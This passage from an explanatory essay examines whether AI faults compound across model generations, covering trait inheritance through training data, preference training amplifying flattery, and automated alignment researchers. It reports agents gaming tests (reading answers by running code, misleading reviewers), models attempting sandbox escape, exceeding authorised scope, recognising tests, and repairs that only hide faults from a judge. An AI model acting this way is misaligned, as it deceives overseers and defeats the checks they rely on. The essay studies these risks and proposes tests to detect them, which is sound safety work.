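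Nief and colleagues doubt that it is a stable channel. The effect depended on LoRA, a training method that saves computing power by leaving the original model unchanged and training a small add-on. It disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also largely disappeared when the test prompt began with different instructions from those used in training. Removing the opening instructions, for example, cut the wolf figure from 50.4% to 12.9%. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI models trained through the company's public service, which uses a method OpenAI doesn't disclose.

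A successor trained from scratch would probably avoid this kind of inheritance, but one made by further training the same base model might not. Openly faulty data is a more ordinary danger because it can pass on flaws even when the two models don't share a base. A model that writes badly designed graders could teach any successor to cheat, and learning to cheat sometimes changes a model's other behaviour.

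### What happens after ten generations

Cloud and colleagues studied only one handover from teacher to student. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a trait through ten handovers. They trained a small Qwen model until it mentioned owls every time they asked it to choose an animal. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on number sequences from that model, used the copy's numbers to train the next, and so on. The share of answers mentioning owls fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% by the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

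The trait faded more slowly in later generations. Each early generation kept about 86% of the previous one's owl mentions, and each later generation kept about 93%. Multiplying by the same factor 50 times, as in the invented example, would have exaggerated the loss.

When Vo and colleagues removed the standard instructions at the start of the prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity still showed part of the shift that the first teacher's training had caused. Adding the tenth generation's internal shift to the original model made it mention owls in about 19% of answers, even without the standard instructions. A developer who relied on the models' answers would have wrongly concluded that the trait was gone.

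The experiment used one harmless trait in a small model. The researchers chose two of the three chains because their teachers produced plenty of usable data, so a typical chain might lose the trait sooner. Ten generations are too few to show whether the trait would eventually vanish.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether traits could grow instead. They gave each model one of seven traits, including flattery, misanthropy and misalignment, and repeatedly trained new models on their predecessors' output. When every generation started from a fresh copy of the original and learned by imitation, traits mostly held steady or faded. Only 12 of the 270 runs that used documents produced clear growth. Models whose traits grew this way tended to become less coherent, and one ended up answering mostly in emojis.

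By contrast, traits grew reliably under *preference training*, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others. In each round, the researchers continued training the latest model and taught it to prefer its own recent answers to the original model's. The answers remained fairly coherent as the traits grew. Restarting from the original model each round instead almost always prevented the growth.

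This is more worrying than the owls, because companies do use preference training, and the people who rate answers may favour flattery. Roe and colleagues suggest limiting how many rounds build directly on one another. That is practical, but a company under pressure to improve its models quickly might not want to give up the gains from earlier rounds.

### Whether recent models behave better

Flaws neither shrink nor grow steadily across successive commercial models. Claude Mythos 5 showed biased reasoning and recklessness, and Anthropic had reported milder forms of both in earlier system cards. This looks like compounding, but the company partly blamed its choice of which version to release and did not find that the model had inherited the faults from a predecessor.

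In Anthropic's re-enactments of its incidents, models tried to escape a sandbox less often with each release in the Opus, Sonnet and Mythos lines. But the newest Opus model took severely harmful actions in the hacking exercise more often than the oldest. The newer models may also have been better at recognising a test. Chan and colleagues report that recent systems are harder to oversee, so a fall in observed faults is less reassuring.

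OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The newer model was not safe enough to release, but the developer's tests caught the problem. Shelving a model protects the public, but it wouldn't protect a successor if the company had already used that model to write training data or grade answers. Ord's concern that one misaligned system could corrupt every later one therefore also applies to unreleased models.

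### AI that repairs AI

The hopeful possibility is that AI systems will find and fix faults faster than they pass them on. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an early test from April. The agents had to find ways for a weak model to train a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Their score was the share of the possible improvement that the strong model achieved:

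$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model's result} - \text{weak teacher's result}}{\text{best possible result} - \text{weak teacher's result}}.$$

If the weak teacher got 60% of answers right and the strong model could get at most 80%, a score of 70% would recover half the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. The copies had not worked on mathematics or coding, but their best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. When Anthropic tried that method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training systems, it found no statistically significant improvement.

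The agents also tried to cheat. In a coding task, the strong model was supposed to learn from the weak teacher whether pieces of code were correct. One agent instead ran the code and read off the answers. The researchers noticed and disqualified the result. In the full write-up, Anthropic argues that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing good tests of them.

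*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) covers ten faults that already have public tests, including deception, power-seeking, reward hacking and going along with a user's mistaken beliefs. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed methods, used them to train small open models for about 30 minutes, and tried again after seeing the scores.

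The best methods closed from 26% of the gap to a perfect score, for caving in to users, to 96%, for reward hacking. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved scores on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to larger models, in one case 4.7 times the size. The agents' methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, but each researcher had only up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents could pick the best of roughly 150 attempts per fault.

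The experiment closest to a model repairing its successor used Claude Sonnet 5 and an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for Anthropic's full training. Unlike the April result, this one involved a model close to a commercial one, and the model doing the repair was slightly weaker than the one being repaired.

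### When the repairer is also the judge

A flawed system might approve its own bad repairs. In the August study, copies of Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed suspected cheating, so they may have shared blind spots.

Searching through many possible repairs makes this worse. Suppose three of 150 possible repairs remove a fault and five only hide it from the judge. If the judge gives all eight the same top score, the chance of choosing one that only hides the fault is five in eight. A longer search may find more real repairs, but it also gives the agents more chances to find something that fools the judge.

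To limit cheating, Chen and colleagues used fixed rules instead of an AI judge in some of their tests and gave the agents no access to the final test. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the cheating produced a method that the researchers reported as a success. However, the monitor could have missed subtler cases, and the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

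The evidence from the Opus 4.8 repair is weaker on this point because the same automated audit guided the search and supplied the final score. The study also did not test whether its repairs would survive the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that a successor would normally go through.

According to Chen and colleagues, Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks where people judge the results poorly, because their errors go unnoticed. Public tests reduce that danger for well-known faults, but not for a fault that first appears in a more capable model, since nobody has written a test for it.

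### A test across generations

The existing studies either follow a trait over many generations without trying to repair it, or repair a single model. A better test would do both. Researchers would start many chains of small models with known faults, such as altering tests to make them pass. In each chain, the current model would write the training data for the next one, train it and look for problems. The researchers would vary two conditions separately:

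- **The starting point:** each generation begins from a fresh base or continues from its predecessor.
- **The checker:** people, a model from another developer, or the builder itself decides whether a repair has worked.

A separate team would test every generation for the planted faults and for new ones. It would keep its tests secret from the builders, use several kinds of prompt and measure the models' internal activity, because a trait may appear only in some settings. If faults faded even when each builder checked its own work, there would be much less reason to fear that they compound. If they faded only under outside checks, safety would depend on whether companies kept paying for those checks as the loop sped up. If they grew while the builders reported success, Favaro and Clark's worry would have direct experimental support.

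Fifty chains of ten generations would give 500 handovers. If a safety property had a 1% chance of being lost at each handover, researchers would have less than a 1% chance of seeing no losses, so seeing none would be strong evidence that the risk was lower. Ruling out a risk of 0.1% with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 handovers without a loss.

No company could afford that many chains of its largest models. But a company could keep every model it builds, record which ones helped train or test which others, and run each new safety test on all of them. When someone found a fault in the latest model, the company could check which earlier models had it and whether they had helped build the later ones.
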